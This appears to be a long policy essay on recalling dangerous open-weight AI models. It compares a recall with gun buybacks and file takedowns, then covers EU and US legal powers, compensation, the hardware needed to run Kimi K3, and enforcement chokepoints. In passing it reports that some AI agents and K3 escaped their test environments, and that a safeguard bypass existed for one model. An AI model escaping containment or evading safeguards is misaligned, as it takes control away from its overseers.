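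In early 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. If this meant four-fifths of the copies no longer existed, the result would be better than most estimates of what Australia's gun buyback achieved and would undermine much of the case against recalling files.

Fortra's counts almost certainly don't include every pirated copy that still exists. Fortra has not published the counts or its method, but an outsider can observe a copy only when somebody puts it on a server that others can reach over the internet, not when it sits on a criminal's laptop. The Record's wording, copies "used in the wild", is probably closer to what Fortra measured. Fortra also continues to check cleaned-up sites in case the software reappears, which would make little sense if the copies were gone.

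The number of active servers can fall by 80 per cent without anyone losing a copy. Suppose criminals start 20 servers a week. If each server runs for five weeks, 100 are running at any moment. If the authorities close each one after a week, only 20 are. Fortra says that the average time between detection and takedown is now under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. It does not give the earlier average or say whether the 80 per cent figure compares two moments or two longer periods, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall came from faster takedowns and how much from criminals giving up.

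Either way, the campaign probably did some good, because an idle copy on a disk harms nobody and a server that runs for one week can do less damage than one that runs for five. The campaign needed no cooperation from holders, and it avoided the problem of selective return because it targeted copies that people were using, many of them in attacks.

Fortra sells the product and has an interest in showing that it has the abuse under control, and nobody outside the campaign seems to have checked the 80 per cent figure. Fortra's Bob Erdman also acknowledged to ITPro that criminals had adapted by moving their operations elsewhere or using less popular tools, so total attacks may have fallen less than attacks using Cobalt Strike. The campaign also requires continuing work, whereas a gun that police destroyed in 1997 needed no further attention. Fortra and its partners still send notices and have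 automated part of the process to keep up.

The method would only partly carry over to AI. Someone can run a downloaded model on an offline computer, where no outside observer would see it. But many people use such models through other people's services. Wang and colleagues found two companies that together offered 3,930 of the image models in their study through APIs, and a company with customers is as visible as a Cobalt Strike server. Authorities could close such services without learning who else has the files.

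### Gun designs in Australia

In Australia, a person with a 3D printer and a digital design can make a gun that has no serial number and appears on no register. Making one is illegal throughout the country, but possessing the design is illegal in only some states and territories, according to *The availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians*, a study by Voce and Morgan (2026) for the Australian Institute of Criminology. New South Wales is one of the places where police act on possession of the file alone. In September 2021, its counter-terrorism officers arrested a suspected right-wing extremist for possessing a design.

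Voce and Morgan cite earlier researchers who easily found the designs on the public internet, and others who found them on darknet markets in 2019 for an average of A$77. In their own survey of 9,951 adults in November 2024, 2.4 per cent had seen designs or similar files for sale on the public internet and 0.9 per cent had seen them on the darknet. In the same survey, 114 people, or 1.1 per cent, said that they or someone they knew had bought or traded such files.

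That 1.1 per cent cannot reliably be converted into a number of holders, because one buyer with ten acquaintances in the survey could produce eleven positive answers. However, the question did not cover people who had downloaded a design for free. The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and Voce and Morgan caution against applying the results to all Australians. Mitchell's *Emergence of printed weapons complicates gun crackdown* nevertheless describes them as a share of the nation's adults.

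The researchers asked about acquaintances partly because buying the files is a crime in some places, and they could not fairly ask people to confess. Once a ban on possessing a model took effect, the government would likewise find it harder to learn how many people had the model, and so what share of copies it had collected.

Of the 114 people who said yes, nearly 10 per cent said they owned a gun without a licence, compared with 0.2 per cent of those who said no. They were also more likely to report having physically hurt somebody in the past year (16.9 against 2.3 per cent). The first figure comes from only ten people, and the person with the criminal record may not be the one who bought the file. But this group is very different from the farmers and target shooters who queued at police stations in 1997, and an offer of money for surrendered designs would probably appeal to few people in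 it.

So far police have had more success seizing printed guns than controlling the designs. Officers in Western Australia seized 21 privately made printed guns from one Perth home in 2024, and operations across several states in October 2025 recovered 281 home-made and printed guns or parts. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Tackling firearms through intelligence* says such weapons are not yet widespread and nobody has attributed a death to them, but warns that printers are improving and instructions are widely available online. Australia is spending A$161.3 million over four years on a national register of guns, suppressors and licence holders, due by July 2028, but no register could keep track of the designs.

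A printed gun is a physical object that police can seize before it hurts anyone. When a model writes a fraudulent email or an attack on a computer system, it produces another file, and the victim may be the first to notice it.

Voce and Morgan want stronger laws against possession, publicity so that people know downloading a design is an offence, and more monitoring by the websites that host designs. They do not suggest paying anyone. A possession offence gives police a charge to bring when they find a design on a suspect's computer, and it may also deter curious hobbyists. But police have to search the computer first, and they have no reason to search most holders' computers.

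### Comparing the cases

| Files | Spread before action | Who acted, and how | What remained | How anyone measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | On several torrents within weeks | Meta, by copyright notice to GitHub | Torrents outside GitHub's reach | No count |
| Claude Code source, 2026 | Link viewed 29 million times in about a day | Anthropic, by copyright notices | A rewritten version, a month later | Reports on individual repositories |
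| Two research datasets, 2019 | In wide research use | The makers, by closing download pages | One original and derivatives of both | Web searches and a sample of papers |
| Image models of real people, 2025 | More than 30,000 on one site | Civitai, by deletion | More than 5,000 on another site | Hashes of deleted files |
| Pirated Cobalt Strike, 2023–25 | Attempts on 1.5 million devices | A US court, companies and police, by closing servers and domains | A fifth of the copies formerly observed | Fortra's own monitoring |
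| Gun designs, Australia | On public sites and darknet markets | Some states, by banning possession | Designs still on sale | Online survey and web searches |

None of these schemes offered money, so they provide no direct evidence of how many holders would accept it, but they do suggest who would refuse. The volunteers who archived Civitai's models wanted to keep them available, and a modest payment would hardly have changed their minds. It also would not have tempted a criminal who could use a copy of Cobalt Strike to extort a ransom.

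The researchers who used DukeMTMC are the most likely exception. Giving up the dataset meant they could no longer compare their results directly with earlier work, but they had no attachment to those particular videos. A new dataset of similar quality, made with the consent of the people in it, would probably have persuaded more of them than cash would have. The equivalent for a business that has built a product on a dangerous model would be help moving to a safer one.

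## Who could order a recall, and what would be paid for

In most of those cases, a company or university chose to act. A government would need legal authority to make people give up a model, and would have to decide whether it owed them compensation. The European Union has a law that mentions recalling AI models, and in June 2026 the United States forced a company to switch off two models.

### The European recall power

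The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to "withdraw or recall the model". It may hold talks with the provider first, and it can make the provider's own safety commitments legally binding instead of making such a request. The Commission can back such requests with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

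The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may be unable to use the powers on many of the open models that people already have until then.

The Act does not define recalling a model. The definitions of recall and withdrawal in the European Commission's *Article 3* cover only AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Recalling a system means trying to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled after deployers have received it. Withdrawing a system means trying to keep it off the market while it is still in the supply chain. Other definitions in the list, such as "placing on the market", do mention models, so the omission could matter in court. The sensible reading is that recall and withdrawal mean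 the same for models as for systems.

On that reading, the power suits hosted models much better than downloaded ones, because returning a file to its provider achieves little when the holder can keep a copy. The Act's definition of "deployers" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition of a recall doesn't cover a hobbyist's copy at home. Withdrawal has a similar gap, because supplying a model counts as making it available on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity. That would seem to leave out a volunteer who shares the file for free by torrent.

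The request also goes to the provider, not to the holders. A provider could take the weights off its own pages, ask hosting sites to do the same, write to the business customers it knows about and offer them a safer model. But it may be unable to cancel the holders' permission to use the old one. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which makes the permission irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. Meta's Llama licence requires users to delete the model if Meta terminates the agreement, but Meta can generally terminate it only when a user has broken the terms.

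Since the Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" a result, a provider that did all this might have complied even if most copies survived. However, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested turn out to be ineffective. The regulation also lets it act urgently, before opening a formal case, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. The example given of an urgent measure is preventing a model from being made available on the market, which is a withdrawal.

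The Commission does not appear to have asked for a recall of any model so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had reached outside systems, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December, a spokesperson said, it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

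Those cases involve agents that escaped from tests inside the companies, so they would not show how the power works on downloaded copies. Experts disagree about whether the power applies to models still in testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) also quotes the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit, who warns that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is now using another. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties last until the model's "retirement". A hosted model has a clear retirement date, but people can keep running an open-weight model for years after its developer retires it.

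### The American withdrawal of June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the US government on 12 June 2026 ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Both models are hosted and share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and considered the bypass minor.

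Under the letter, a licence would be required before any foreign person could use the models, S&P Global (2026) reports. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the government ordered Anthropic to delete the models or to cut off Americans. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it did not try to separate its customers by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

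Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation that lets the department inform a particular person that specific exports need a licence. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly sent such private letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A private letter is enough when one company controls access to a model, but if thousands of people have copies, the government has to reach all of them. Everyone else would also learn from a public announcement which file to look for.

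The government relaxed the order in stages. A letter of 26 June dropped the licence requirement for approved organisations using Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

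Anthropic could cut and restore access because customers never had the weights. It stopped answering their requests and later started again, and nobody had to return a file or prove that they had deleted one. This was a withdrawal rather than a recall, although Anthropic objected to the government "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

The same order would have done little about an open-weight model. It could have stopped the developer from sending the file to more foreigners, but someone running a copy they had already downloaded isn't exporting anything. American export rules also generally exempt software and technology that the public can obtain freely. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for some model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

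Even for hosted models, the legal basis is open to question. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter covered the models themselves, not any particular output. The government may therefore have been restricting access to outputs that did not yet exist. Yet the Commerce Department holds that potential access does not count as releasing a technology. No court appears to have ruled on this before the department lifted the controls.

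The withdrawal may have made later withdrawals harder. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reports that it led businesses, especially in Europe, to doubt whether they could rely on American hosted models for anything essential, and that more American companies were discussing open models. A company that downloads an open model in case of another shutdown holds a copy that governments cannot switch off, so frequent shutdowns of hosted models could lead to many more such copies.

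### When a government has to pay

Article 93 does not provide for compensation, and the US government does not appear to have offered any to Anthropic or its customers. A law that made holders delete their own copies would interfere more directly with private property, so a constitutional duty to pay might apply.

Australia's constitution allows the federal Parliament to make laws for acquiring property only "on just terms", which normally means fair compensation. The states, which passed the gun bans in 1996, have no such duty under their own constitutions. But the High Court had ruled in 1949 that the federal government could not avoid its duty by agreeing with a state to take property on worse terms. Paying gun owners was therefore both legally safe and politically sensible.

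Whether the government had to pay for a recalled model would depend largely on whether it had acquired any property. In 2012 the High Court rejected tobacco companies' challenge to a law that removed their logos from cigarette packets, because the government had gained no property even though the companies had lost much of the use of their trade marks. An order to delete a file looks similar. If the government also took the hard drive, it would be acquiring property and would probably have to pay for the drive.

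In the United States, the Fifth Amendment prohibits taking private property for public use without just compensation. Reuter and Mouzos report the legal scholar Franklin Zimring's view that a new American gun ban would probably have to include an offer of compensation. (Their footnote puts this clause in the Fourth Amendment, which covers searches and seizures.)

More recent cases differ on whether the government must pay. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that it must pay when it physically takes someone's goods, in that case a farmer's raisins. Three years later, the federal government told owners of bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, to destroy them or hand them in without payment. Federal courts rejected the owners' claims for compensation. The Supreme Court later struck down the rule because the agency had exceeded its powers, not because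 it had failed to pay. The bump stock cases are a closer precedent for deleting a banned model than the raisin case is.

It is also unclear what property someone has in a free download. They own the disk and have permission to use the weights on the developer's terms, but the same permission is open to everyone else. If they have fine-tuned the model, they may have a stronger claim to their own changes. American courts usually base compensation on market value and exclude lost profits, and a file that anyone could download for free has a market value close to zero. A government might therefore owe most holders nothing or a token amount.

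Before release, developers could add a licence term requiring holders to delete the model if a regulator found it dangerous. Anyone who downloaded the model would then have accepted the risk of a recall, which would weaken later claims for compensation. The term would not help to find holders, and dishonest ones would ignore it, but it would cost very little to add.

### Who would actually lose something

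A recall might damage the reputation of an open-weight model's developer, and the developer would lose income if it also sold access to a hosted version. But paying for the weights themselves would compensate it for something it had chosen to give away.

Hosting sites would lose one of the many models they offer. Companies that run open models on their own servers and sell access to them would lose more, though they could usually offer customers another model on the same machines. These companies resemble the gun dealers in 1996, who could claim compensation for lost business as well as for stock.

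The largest losses would probably fall on firms that have built products on the model. Suppose a software company downloads a model for free and spends $300,000 adapting and testing it for hospitals. After a recall, it can reuse its training data and most of its tests, so moving to another model costs $120,000. Compensation should cover that $120,000, plus any income the company loses during the move. Paying the market price of the file would give it nothing, and refunding the $300,000 would give it far more than it lost.

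The June withdrawal shows what such a move involves. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that sent requests to the disabled models, directly or indirectly. Before switching to a replacement, they also had to consider promises to customers, restrictions on data, testing procedures and industry rules. A company that runs its own copy would have much of the same work. Unlike the customers in June, who had no notice, it could schedule that work if the recall had a deadline.

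An individual who uses the model to summarise documents may be able to switch to another in an afternoon. Someone who values a model because nobody else can control it loses more. A hosted replacement wouldn't make up for that loss, which has no obvious price.

### Pricing a free file

Australia could base its price list on what guns had sold for before the massacre, but a free model has no past sale price. If payments were based on training cost, and a developer had spent $100 million training a model that 100,000 people downloaded, each person would get $1,000 despite having paid nothing toward the training. Payments based on the model's value to each holder would depend on what holders claimed, and the most dangerous users might value it most.

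Any flat payment per copy also gives owners a reason to make more copies. A small model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a one-terabyte drive holds 125 copies. At $20 a copy, an owner could fill the drive in under two hours and collect $2,500. Officials would presumably notice 125 identical files, but the owner could spread them over several drives and ask friends to hand some in.

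A limit of one payment per person would stop anyone from being paid for several copies, but the money would still attract people who had never wanted the model. Suppose 10,000 people have it and the government offers each of them $100. If another 30,000 download it to claim the money, the cost rises from $1 million to $4 million and four times as many people have had the model. Some of the new holders will keep a copy.

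Reuter and Mouzos make a related argument about guns, citing a similar one that Mullin made in 2001. They explain that a buyback acts as a price guarantee, because someone thinking of buying a gun knows the state may later buy it back. A buyback can therefore increase demand even if it ends after a few weeks, because people may expect another. Reuter and Mouzos add that it can give people a reason to steal guns.

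The chance of a future buyback lowers the expected cost of buying an item. If the item costs *p*, and there is a chance *q* that the state will later pay *P* for it, the expected net cost is *p* − *qP*. A rifle that costs $800, with a 20 per cent chance of a $500 buyback, has an expected net cost of $700. The discount might persuade a few more people to buy one, but they would still have to pay the full $800 up front.

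When the file is free, *p* is zero, so the expected net cost is negative. If people think that one open model in fifty will lead to a $100 payment, each download is worth $2 to them. A drive holding 125 small models then has an expected value of $250, which may be more than the drive cost. After a government paid for one recall, people might collect every new model in the hope of another.

This objection is weaker against a mandatory gun buyback than against the voluntary American ones that Reuter and Mouzos had in mind. Once Australia had banned the guns and their import, owners could not legally buy more to sell to the state, and payment at the old market price would have left them little profit anyway. A ban on a model would also make new copies illegal, but import controls could not stop someone from copying a file at home.

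### Paying without rewarding copies

A government could limit payment to holders who were on record before it announced the recall, so that it would not pay for copies made afterward. The record might be a developer's list of people who had registered to download the weights, or the accounts of companies that rented servers to run them. The government would have to keep the cutoff date secret until it had passed, because people might otherwise rush to make copies, as Civitai's users did when they heard about the ban.

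This rule would miss everyone who downloaded the file anonymously or got it from a friend. It would also pay some people who deleted it long ago, because a download record doesn't show what is on a disk today. And if people expected more recalls, they would register for every new model. The rule prevents a rush after the announcement, but the payments still need to be small enough that collecting models isn't worthwhile.

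Reimbursing switching costs avoids most of this. The software company with the hospital product would submit its bills for moving to another model, and the state might cover 75 per cent of the $120,000 total. The company would pay the remaining $30,000, which gives it a reason to keep the bill down. Someone who had just downloaded a copy would have no switching costs to claim. The state could also require an audit as a condition of payment.

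Some companies would inflate their bills or charge the state for an upgrade they had already planned. Covering the cost also makes companies less careful about which model they choose. With a 10 per cent chance of a recall, the hospital company faces an expected switching cost of $12,000 if it pays in full, but $3,000 if the state covers three-quarters. It would then pick the riskier model whenever that saved it more than $3,000. The state could reduce this problem by refusing claims from companies that adopted the model after a public warning.

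Paying only the developer would be simple, because there is just one recipient and nobody gains by copying the file. But holders would have no reason to delete their copies. Worse, it could reward developers for releasing dangerous models. Reuter and Mouzos mention that paying farmers to give up coca can similarly encourage more people to grow it. The Commission can already, without paying, ask a provider to withdraw a model, so money makes most sense for things the law can't demand. For example, a government might pay a foreign developer outside its reach to delay a release or build a safer replacement.

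The last option is to reward people who report copies that others have kept. The Commission's AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, but it is for reporting AI companies and is not a bounty on files. A reward would raise the chance that a holder who lies about deletion gets caught. In the earlier example of a $200 copy and a $10,000 fine, lying loses money on average once the chance of detection is above 2 per cent. If informants exposed one liar in thirty, the expected fine would be about $333, which exceeds the $200.

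The reward would have to be smaller than the fine, or one friend could report another and they could split the profit. Informants could also create the offence they report, by copying an 8-gigabyte model onto a colleague's laptop in less than a minute or by uploading it to a website. The state should therefore pay only for evidence that somebody has used the model since the deadline, such as server records covering several weeks. Companies produce plenty of that evidence, and many employees can see it, but a hobbyist who runs the model alone at home may leave no records that anyone else sees.

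## Limiting use when copies cannot be collected

Payments and informants may fail to recover a hobbyist's hidden copy, but the copy does no harm until somebody runs it. A government could therefore make a dangerous model hard to find and hard to rent computers for, and ban building it into products, rather than keep trying to collect every copy. This partial recall could succeed even if thousands of copies remained on disks, as long as few people managed to use them.

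Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, comes closest to arguing for such limits. In August 2026 the US government's voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of new AI models apparently exempted open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to test them and outlaw any that fail.

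### The gun-control comparison

The usual reply is that nobody could enforce such a ban. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". Peng argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

MacCarthy likens Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments banned guns anyway, and they also ban copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, knowing that some people will break the law. MacCarthy adds that a model ban would be harder to break than Peng assumes. A bad actor would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. A banned model would end up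 on the dark web, where stolen credit cards are sold and ordinary businesses don't shop.

The comparison with guns is the weakest part of this argument. MacCarthy credits gun bans with a "great improvement of public safety", but Australia's reforms probably had little effect on ordinary murders, and British handgun crime was close to its old level within four years. Those bans also removed guns from the people who complied. Illegal images are a better comparison because they are files too. Police have never eliminated them, but reputable sites remove them and few people come across them by accident. A government could realistically hope for a similar result with a banned model, although far more people would have a lawful reason to want it.

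A bad actor who has neither the model file nor a powerful computer needs a platform or a cloud company to use the model. Anyone who downloaded it before the ban and owns a machine that can run it needs neither. The number of people who can do this depends mostly on the model's size.

Peng's reply is also only partly right. One leading open model takes up 1.56 terabytes. Downloading it takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits a second, but 21 minutes at a data centre with a connection a hundred times faster. The delay would help a government that acted in the first few days, but not one that discovered the danger months later.

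Peng also underestimates how much bad actors depend on people who obey the law. Most of them can't shrink a huge model to fit cheaper machines or write the software that runs it. Legitimate companies and volunteers do that work and publish the results. If a ban came early enough, they would never do much of this work, and only people with more skill and money could use the model.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

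The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the model's full weights on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. During those eleven days, people outside the company could use K3 only as a hosted model, so China's government could have withdrawn it by ordering one company to do so.

K3 fits on a two-terabyte external drive. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form, according to *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model. The download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot left some of the weights at 16 bits, as Unsloth's *Kimi K3* notes.

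Running K3 is much harder than storing it. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, or short piece of text, but it uses different ones each time, so the computer needs fast access to all of them. A deployment guide on Hugging Face recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 processors or sixteen of the older B200s. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold the weights alone. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model, one user estimates that 21 or 22 H100 processors would be enough. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $25,000 in early 2025, so that many would cost more than $500,000.

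People have found cheaper ways to run it, at a cost in speed and quality:

| Equipment | Version of K3 | Tokens a second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300 processors | Original, 1.56 TB | 118–370, on the similar GB300 | Available to rent |
| Sixteen small Nvidia DGX Spark computers | Original, 1.56 TB | Not reported | Just over $100,000 |
| Four Apple Mac Studios | Compressed, 817 GB | 14.7 | About $64,000 |
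| One MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory | Compressed, about 1.05 TB | 0.33 | One laptop |

The Mac Studio figures come from *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio about a demonstration by the hardware enthusiast Alex Ziskind. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application, compared with 15 minutes for a cloud service running other models. Apple has since discontinued that version of the computer, so a new cluster might cost more.

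The laptop result, which its developers posted on Moonshot AI's page, depends on reading weights from the laptop's internal drive as the model needs them. At 0.33 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 25 minutes. K3 always writes out its reasoning before answering, so a difficult question could easily take all night. This speed is too slow for most purposes, including automated attacks on computer systems, which need thousands of steps, but it would be tolerable for someone who wanted answers to three or four dangerous questions.

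Small models have no such hardware barrier. The same laptop software runs a 48-billion-weight model from a 19-gigabyte file at 8.9 tokens a second, using 8 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, the 500-token answer takes under a minute.

Nobody appears to have counted the people who could run K3 privately at a useful speed. Thousands of companies, universities and government agencies probably own suitable servers. Individuals with a suitable cluster at home more likely number in the thousands than the millions, since one costs as much as a luxury car. A successful ransomware gang could easily afford one. Hundreds of millions of people must own a computer that can run a small model. Controls on use therefore have some chance of working for a model the size of K3, but very little for one that fits on a laptop.

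### Hosting sites, links, clouds and businesses

A model passes through several companies before it reaches most of its users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

A **hosting site** is the easiest of these to reach. Hugging Face is an American company, and the government could order it to remove K3 and block new uploads. The order would also have to cover derivatives, such as the compressed versions of K3 that Unsloth publishes under its own account. Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Volunteers re-uploaded thousands of image models after Civitai's ban, but K3 is far bigger and so harder to share. A home connection that sends 100 megabits a second could supply only about 250 full copies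 a year, although BitTorrent lets many users split the uploading.

The order would not remove K3 from ModelScope, a Chinese site that Moonshot also links to, or from anyone's disk. It might also conflict with the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

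**Restricting search results and links** offers the least control. Search engines could drop pages that offer the model, which would stop some people who look for it out of curiosity. But anyone who knows the address of a foreign site doesn't need a search engine, and people can share links in private chats. A ban on links would also apply to news stories and research papers that include them, so it could harm free expression more than it limits the model's spread.

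**Cloud providers** matter most for K3, because most people who want to run it at a useful speed have to rent the hardware. Some companies sell access to K3 as a finished service, and because they advertise, the authorities can find them and close the service. A customer who rents eight B300s and loads a private copy is much harder to notice. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, promotes this arrangement to developers who can't afford to buy the machines. The provider can see that a customer is using the processors heavily, but not necessarily which model is running on them. Scanning customers' disks would expose their secrets, and a customer who wanted to hide the model could keep it encrypted until running it.

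A less intrusive rule would require providers to verify and record who rents machines this large. It would not stop a patient criminal with false papers, but the records would help police investigate an attack. The US government already regulates access to rented hardware for other reasons. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports new rules against remote use of advanced American chips. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), one rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. These rules control who gets the chips but not which models people run on them.

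Business users are easy to find and have a lot to lose. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes restrictions Congress is considering that would work through government contracts. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or buying software built on them. A Senate defence bill would keep named Chinese developers' models, including Moonshot's, out of the Defense Department, along with models "substantially derived" from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. The Senate bill would supply a legal definition of a derivative, though courts would still have to decide how much is substantial. Neither measure had become law by mid-October.

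A ban on business use could end most everyday use of a model, but it would not affect criminals or foreign companies, so it would do little to reduce deliberate misuse. It would do more to prevent accidents. MacCarthy mentions security researchers' finding that K3 escaped its test environment, as some closed models have. If a model is liable to do that, even an honest company adds to the danger by giving the model access to its computer systems.

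### Buying back or registering the hardware

Hardware is the last point of control and the closest to the Australian case, because an owner who surrenders a server keeps no copy of it. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls control of computing power the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable whereas software costs almost nothing to copy.

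Buying back servers would be less targeted than buying back a dangerous type of rifle, because a server can run any model and most models are harmless. A government that bought 1,000 servers at $500,000 each would spend $500 million, mostly on machines that had never run K3. The former owners could then rent similar machines abroad or spend the money on newer ones. A buyback makes more sense for old equipment that companies are about to sell to unvetted buyers, since it is cheaper and the seller no longer needs it.

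Registration would be cheaper and would let owners keep their machines. New Zealand's police accounted for 95 per cent of the guns they had on record, but perhaps a quarter of those they did not. A register of large AI servers could likewise help a government tell owners about a ban or inspect their machines. It would list who could run K3 quickly, but would not reveal who was running it.

The register would also miss anyone who built a cluster from ordinary computers. A DGX Spark costs around $6,500 and a single one can't run K3 at a useful speed, so the state would have to register every small machine or notice when somebody bought sixteen. A threshold low enough to cover the laptop that runs K3 at 0.33 tokens a second would require a large part of the population to register.

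Chips also do not always stay where governments want them. Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese companies, despite US and Chinese restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A White House official separately alleged that Moonshot had used restricted chips in Thailand. If the reports are right, export controls made Moonshot's work harder but did not stop it from producing one of the most capable open models yet released.

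### Replacement by other models

Australia could cut off its supply of semi-automatic rifles by stopping imports, because domestic production for private buyers was negligible. But a replacement for a banned AI model can be downloaded for free, and its developer may have good reason to publish it.

If the United States had completely suppressed K3 in late July, the best substitute would have been GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that anyone could already download. ComplexDiscovery gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on a broad index of AI ability, compared with 57 for K3. On command-line tasks, Moonshot reports 82.7 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 88.3 per cent for K3. The gap was much wider on a test of demanding software work, where GLM-5.2 scored 46.2 and K3 scored 67.5. Suppression would therefore have made a real difference only on the hardest tasks.

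A ban on GLM-5.2 would not have been effective for long. Z.AI followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, and the American start-up Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in October. Meta planned to publish weights too. Each new release would need its own test and possibly its own ban, and a developer could distil a banned model into a new one.

Falling costs would weaken the hardware barrier as well. Suppose the cost of running a model as capable as K3 halved every year. Someone who needs $64,000 of equipment today, like the four Mac Studios, would need $16,000 worth in two years and $4,000 worth in four. Smaller models could lower the cost even if hardware prices stayed the same. This would make a hardware register less effective, since a future model with K3's abilities might run on a machine that nobody would think to register.

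The compressed versions of K3 are an early sign of this. Unsloth's smallest version takes up 594 gigabytes instead of 1,560, and picks the same next token as the original about 79 per cent of the time. Compressing K3 enough to run on an ordinary laptop would probably ruin it. A smaller successor that matches K3 is more likely to run on one.

A partial recall therefore gives defenders time. A year might help a great deal if the danger is a particular weakness in widely used software, because engineers could fix it before the next comparable model came out. It would help much less if the danger were a permanently dangerous recipe.

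### Other countries and the prospects with China

MacCarthy accepts that companies and data centres beyond the reach of American law are the real enforcement problem. MacCarthy proposes cooperation, above all with China, and notes that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. The US could strengthen its position by requiring safety tests for any model sold in the American market, open or closed.

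Cooperation against child abuse and scams is a weaker precedent than it looks, because both governments regard these as crimes and gain nothing from protecting the culprits. Beijing would have to accept that K3, one of China's most successful AI products, was too dangerous before helping to suppress it. Agreement would be easier on a model that gave terrorists a new weapon, since they could use the weapon against either country.

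*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about it, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning might still help if it came before a developer published a model's weights, as in the eleven days when K3 was available only as a hosted model.

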